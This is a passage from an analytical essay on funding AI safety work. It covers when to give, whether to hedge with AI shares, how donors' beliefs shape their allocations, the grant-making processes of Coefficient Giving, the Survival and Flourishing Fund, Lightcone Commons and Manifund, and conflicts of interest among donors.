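Coefficient gives this coming money as one reason for its rush. It wants to seed organisations now so that they can use the new money well, and argues that resources are worth more today than in two years because groups need time to hire and plan. Suppose a group that spends $4 million a year can grow by half each year without losing quality. If it starts now, it can use $9 million a year by late 2028, but if it waits for the Anthropic money to start growing, it will still be a $4 million group when the money arrives.

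Smaller donors have drawn the same conclusion. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, jefftk regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient began to fund it, and does not want to repeat the mistake. He also notes that Anthropic could fail or its employees could prefer other causes.

If that happens, the groups that Coefficient is now expanding will need someone to fund them, which is a good reason to hold some money even on short timelines. A donor could reserve enough to support the strongest grantees for a year or two, and release it for new projects once the employees' money starts to arrive.

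Donors who hold the money may lose interest or change their values before they spend it. Forethought discusses giving it irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. That protects the money's original purpose but makes it harder to act on new information.

### Should the held money be in AI shares?

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when a donor's money is most needed. A climate foundation might buy oil shares so that it has more to spend if the world burns more oil. An AI safety donor might likewise hold AI shares, which would probably rise if AI advanced quickly.

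Suppose AI shares are equally likely to double or halve, while an ordinary fund returns 25% either way. Both turn $1 into $1.25 on average. The table shows the average good done by each dollar invested, if a dollar normally does one unit of good.

| Assumption | AI shares | Ordinary fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money does three times as much good when AI shares double | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| The same, but other donors hold AI shares too | 2.0 | 2.2 |
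| Money does three times as much good when AI shares halve | 1.75 | 2.5 |

The hedge works in the first row. In the second, the rest of the field also gets richer when the shares rise, so each dollar is worth half as much then and twice as much when they fall. The third row might describe a disaster that frightens investors and makes safety work urgent. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises this concern about effective altruism as a whole, because so many of its donors now depend on AI companies. The usual reply is that a crash would more likely mean AI had disappointed people, making safety money less urgent.

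Donors paid in AI shares are therefore hedged against fast progress but exposed to a crash. They also have a financial reason to hope that AI is safe, which could affect their judgement.

Even the basic hedge may be weak. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* finds that a diversified portfolio enlarged by borrowing usually does better. Across many industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was only 0.21, and close to zero after subtracting the movement of the whole market. Semiconductor shares tracked progress on AI tests barely better than the S&P 500 did. But the data stop in the early 2020s, when AI was a small part of Google's business. Anthropic sells little besides AI, so its shares should follow AI progress more closely. Even so, the field already has so much wealth in Anthropic that a donor free to sell should move a good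 part of any held money into other investments.

### Which spending can wait?

Field-building loses most from delay, because training takes a long time to produce results, even if it is funded today. Governance work also needs staff in place early, as the sudden demand for evaluators showed. But influence fades, and at Cook and Corlouer's rate, half of the goodwill a group builds in Congress this year will be gone by late 2029. That favours paying for experts and legal drafts now, while keeping most of the lobbying money until a bill is moving. Waiting may save less than this suggests, because they also expect influence to become up to 50 times as expensive as it was in 2015.

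Money for the next federal elections has to arrive before the vote in November 2028, or before the primaries earlier that year. Manifund names the 2028 election as one reason not to wait until 2029. Donors can hold election money until the candidates are known, as long as they don't put it in a foundation or donor-advised fund.

Technical research money pays for people and computing. If the cost of an automated experiment halves in a year, a dollar held until then buys 1.10 × 2 × 0.80 = 1.76 times as many experiments as a dollar spent now, after allowing for the chance that the window closes. Salaries do not fall that way, and people still have to check the agents' work. Research done early also keeps most of its value, about 86% from 2027 to 2032 if it loses 3% a year. The donor could therefore guarantee a research group's salaries for several years now and release the computing money in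 yearly instalments as prices fall.

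## Why do informed donors divide their money differently, and who should decide?

Donors who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe still spend their money very differently. Some of the differences come from their beliefs about AI and governments, and some only from what other donors already fund.

### What five donors believe

Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for Rethink Priorities and donates his own money, favours policy advocacy because he doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time. In late 2024 he guessed that solving it would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend only $1 billion. He compares a donation to a vote, which matters only if it breaks a tie. With a gap that large, an extra dollar for research is unlikely to decide the outcome.

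He was very unsure of both figures, so the chance was not zero. In his rough model, policy work was still about three times as cost-effective as research, and over 1,000 times with more pessimistic inputs. Research would be more cost-effective if the chance of solving alignment without government action were close to even. His guess about spending already looks low, since philanthropic funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026 alone, though not all of it for research.

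Dickens's choice also depended on believing that governments might act. He used to be even more pessimistic about policy than about research, and changed his mind partly because SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, won wide support before the governor vetoed it. He wants AI development slowed and would rather have blunt rules now than careful rules too late.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 were all for research, covering trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of systems with many agents. Manifund reports that the foundation's wider AI programme also funds work to speed up AI capabilities, which a donor who wanted to slow AI would be very unlikely to do. Schmidt Sciences seems to believe that researchers can make AI safe while it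 advances.

Jaan Tallinn wants restrictions on AI, and his priorities include certifying data centres and creating committees that could veto AI projects. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting inspections in which AI companies check each other's security under independent supervision. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.6 million of his money for each of two groups that favour strong limits on AI, the AI Policy Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but only $289,000 for the training programme MATS. MATS has other large funders and may have had a smaller funding gap, so the difference need not mean that Tallinn thinks little of training.

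Coefficient Giving divides its money among projects that suit different beliefs about AI. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, partly because of coding agents and AI companies' rapid revenue growth, but thinks most of the work would be worth funding even if transformative AI were a long way off. Besides research, Coefficient Giving wants to fund more outside auditors and technology for checking whether countries or companies keep their agreements about AI.

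Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so its spending partly reflects its clients' beliefs. Longview Philanthropy (2026) described its Emerging Challenges Fund as a way to fill strategic gaps and act within days. The fund, which is now closing, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025.

| Belief | Money moves towards | Money moves away from |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI is a few years away | Senior staff, computing, evaluators who can start now | Student programmes |
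| Researchers can solve alignment in time | Technical research | Advocacy for a slowdown |
| They probably can't | Advocacy for limits on AI development | Technical research |
| Governments can regulate AI well | Governance work and advocacy | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Governments will act badly or not at all | Technical research and work with companies | Lobbying |
| Slowing AI would mostly help less careful developers | Research and security | Advocacy for a slowdown |

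These beliefs can favor different uses of money. A donor who thinks that researchers will fail and that governments won't act has no promising option. That donor might do the most good by funding a public campaign to change what governments are willing to do, even if it has little chance of success.

### Splitting a budget between worldviews

A donor who finds several of these beliefs plausible could act on the most likely one or put some money behind each. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued for giving significant money to each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a set of connected beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. He was thinking mainly of disagreements about values, such as how much animals and future generations matter.

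The obvious objection to splitting a budget is that it gives up expected value. In this invented example, the donor thinks researchers can probably solve alignment.

| Good done per $1M | Research | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can solve alignment (60% likely) | 3 | 1 |
| Only regulation would help (40% likely) | 0 | 6 |
| Expected value | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Advocacy has the higher expected value even though the donor thinks the belief behind it is less likely to be true. If the donor splits the money 60:40 to match the probabilities, each $1 million does 2.28 units of good on average, 24% less than if all the money went to advocacy.

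The usual reply is that the donor's model may be wrong. If the 6 should be 2, advocacy is worth only 1.4 and the donor has put everything into the worse use. Such mistakes are common, because the option with the highest estimate is often the one the donor has overestimated most. But a believer in expected value can answer that the donor should lower the 6 to allow for this, and then give everything to whichever use looks best.

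That answer is harder to apply when worldviews differ about values, because there may be no common unit for averaging them. Most disagreements in AI safety are about facts, so Karnofsky's argument for dividing money has less force between research and advocacy than between helping people and helping animals. Diminishing returns within each use give a donor with $1 billion a better reason to divide it. Karnofsky also pointed out that a funder who works in several areas learns about each and can move money faster if the evidence changes.

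In *Hits-based Giving*, also from 2016, Karnofsky argued that a funder should be open to projects that are more than 90% likely to fail, as long as success would do enough good. Venture capitalists invest this way, expecting a few huge successes to pay for many losses. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the Green Revolution, which brought higher-yielding crops to poor countries.

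This approach makes it hard to tell bad judgement from bad luck. If each grant has a 5% chance of success, a funder who makes 20 grants has a 36% chance that none will succeed. The comparison with venture capital is also incomplete for AI safety in an important way, because an investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can leave the world worse off than making no grant.

### When several donors share a field

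Two donors can both want a project funded and still leave it without money because each hopes the other will pay. Suppose a project costs $6 million and each donor thinks it is worth $10 million. A donor who pays gains $4 million, while one who waits gains $10 million if the other pays and nothing otherwise. If each donor has a 40% chance of paying, paying and waiting are equally good on average, so neither donor has a reason to change that chance. There is then a 36% chance that nobody pays and a 16% chance that both do.

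Donors can avoid this by making their gifts depend on each other. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders matched it. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $9.7 million of its $34.3 million as matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. METR was to get $428,000 of its $548,000 this way. The fund also tells other donors about gaps that Tallinn's money did not fill, as in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Matching pledges can do harm if a good group fails to find another donor in time.

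When a field relies on one funder, a single refusal can close a project. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund Coefficient, is poorly placed to support some groups. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* claims that Coefficient can typically recommend grants to other donors that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety. The piece is an appeal for donors, and the advantage would shrink as they filled the gaps. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a new donor should start with good projects that Good Ventures can't easily fund.

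More funders also make it more likely that somebody will pay for a harmful project. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and may have overestimated the project's value.

Suppose each funder has a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. With five funders who judge independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one approves it. With 13, the number in Manifund's table, the chance is 90%. Both figures would be lower in practice, because funders talk to each other and often make the same mistakes. If three of the five independent funders had to approve the project, the chance of approval would fall to 3%.

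A majority rule also blocks good projects that few people understand. If each of five funders has a 30% chance of recognising such a project, there is an 83% chance that at least one will fund it, but only a 16% chance that at least three will. This is why Karnofsky wanted few people to have a say in bold grants. One enthusiast should be enough for a grant that at worst wastes money, such as six months of a researcher's salary. Funders should seek wider agreement before paying for something that could do lasting damage, such as a new AI developer or a campaign that might turn one party against regulation.

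### Four ways of deciding

| Method | Who decides | Speed | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's staff | An investigator and usually one approver | Days to about three months | Colleagues share blind spots, and good groups wait in a queue |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 12 part-time evaluators, then the funders | Six to eight months | Slow decisions and unclear authority |
| Lightcone Commons | 15 part-time evaluators, then the funders | Over two months in its first round; monthly rounds planned | Too little time to investigate |
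| Manifund's regranting | One person with a budget | Days | Nobody checks a bad idea, and people fund those they know |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has the most unusual method, asks each evaluator to estimate how the value of an extra dollar to each applicant falls as the applicant receives more. The funder makes similar estimates of how much to trust each evaluator with money. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the budget, and the funder can adjust the result.

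An applicant can receive money without the support of most evaluators. In 2025 the three evaluators in the "Freedom" track recommended $1.56 million for MIRI, while the six in the "Main" track recommended $46,000. The method therefore resembles worldview diversification, because people with different beliefs can each support the projects they value, but it also exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse.

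The company that runs the fund, Survival and Flourishing Corp, can refuse a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 disputed grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company's early messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The page attributes the error to confusion inside the company and reports that the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility.

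In a September update that Manifund quotes, Ashkie said the process had caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company also refused to make some grants that evaluators had recommended. At least three of the panel's members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had won grants in the 2025 round. They know the field well, but they may have been judging competitors for the same money. The company keeps each organisation's opinion private, which encourages frankness but makes bias harder to spot.

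A check on harmful grants is sensible, but funders should settle who holds the veto before evaluators start work. The fund also has a good way to make grants faster than its main process allows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) explains that people it trusts can approve "Speculation Grants", and that most recipients get the money within a month of approval. About 40 people hold budgets of $400,000–500,000 each for this.

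Lightcone Commons uses a version of the same process that takes applicants and evaluators less time. It charges funders 5%, of which 2% pays the evaluators. Some people can make grants immediately and recover the money from the next round. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and by 1 November Lightcone Commons had not published a list of recipients. The 15 evaluators had about $45 million to divide, an average of $3 million each.

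Manifund gives selected individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets to give away. Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. That is plausible for small grants, but it implies that each regrantor's choices get worse as their budget grows. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $154,000 each. At that rate, a donor giving $200 million a year would need 1,300 regrantors.

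Such a donor therefore needs full-time staff to allocate most of the money. Setting aside 5%, or $10 million a year, would give 50 regrantors $200,000 each to find projects that the staff would miss. Staff could then offer larger grants to the projects that do well. Both groups should send any proposal that could do serious harm to the same reviewers, who should be able to block it.

### Two grants in hindsight

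A funder's past grants should help a donor decide whom to trust, but even the most famous ones are hard to judge. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and that Karnofsky and Amodei lived in the same house.

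Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later the board, which by then included former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The influence of safety-minded directors thus failed when it was tested most severely. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's recruitment post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public account of what went wrong.

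Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was substantial, at roughly three quarters of what Musk gave the nonprofit. But OpenAI had other rich backers and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, so it would probably have grown without the grant. If so, the grant did less harm than its critics suppose, and the main loss was whatever else the money could have funded. It was still a poor bet if its value depended on one board seat, since other directors could outvote whoever held it.

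The second case looks like a clear success. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, the alignment nonprofit that later joined Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grant had bought shares in Timaeus, their value would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million after Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

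This measures how much money Timaeus and its successor attracted, not how much safer they made anyone. By the same measure, the OpenAI grant would be one of the best in the history of philanthropy, since investors came to value OpenAI at $850 billion. Manifund also chose Timaeus as its best example in an appeal for donations, after seeing how the grant had turned out. Other funders later supported Timaeus, so its work might have happened without the grant, only later. Still, $143,000 is a small price for starting a research group that experienced funders went on to support, even if it only saved the founders a year.

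Manifund publishes all its regrants, so a donor could check the failures as well. To test the grantmakers' judgement fairly, the donor could take every grant from one year, ask people who were not involved to judge the results, and compare their assessments with predictions the grantmakers wrote beforehand. Without written predictions, a funder can claim to have foreseen the successes and excuse the failures as reasonable gambles.

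### Donors with a stake in AI

Much of the new money for AI safety comes from people who own shares in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He argues that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, that his profits let him give more, and that his giving matters most if AI advances quickly. Critics reply that a well-known safety donor's investment suggests approval of the company, and that an investor may find it harder to criticise it. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

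Coefficient tries to separate its policy work from profit. According to Manifund, Coefficient and Good Ventures by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Coefficient therefore doesn't profit directly if a law it funds work on makes the shares more valuable. It plans to have invested several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027. Coefficient still has a weaker financial interest in the shares, because if they rise in value, it may need to give the charity less money from other sources. It should therefore keep decisions about policy funding separate from decisions about funding the charity.

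The Astralis Foundation goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and relies on more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. This should help it work with European and Asian officials who distrust American companies. But if every safety group adopted the rule, the field would lose access to the wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff. Groups that judge AI companies or advise governments have the most to gain from refusing such money. A gift from an AI company's shareholder is much less of a risk to a team working on the mathematics of alignment, provided the donor can't suppress its results.

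Conflicts of interest can arise even when a donor has no shares. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. Two of the three regrantors who backed Apollo Research in 2023, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic, whose models Apollo has since tested. Their $335,000 came after Apollo had raised $2 million elsewhere, so Apollo didn't depend on them. But an evaluator should not rely on one company's employees for most of its budget, however good their intentions.

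Some critics object to private money in public policy even when the donor has nothing to gain. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich describes large-scale philanthropy as power that voters cannot remove and the public subsidises through tax deductions. A billionaire who pays for legal drafts, congressional fellows and television advertisements can shape a law far more than an ordinary citizen can.

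Donors reply that elected officials still make the decisions and that AI companies spend far more on influence. That spending is a reason to want a counterweight, but it doesn't make donors more accountable. Reich himself defends foundations that run risky, long-term experiments which governments and companies avoid. His defence suits alignment research and public data on AI much better than it suits election spending. Donors who fund policy work anyway can at least publish each grant promptly, with their reasons, so that lawmakers know who paid for the advice they hear.
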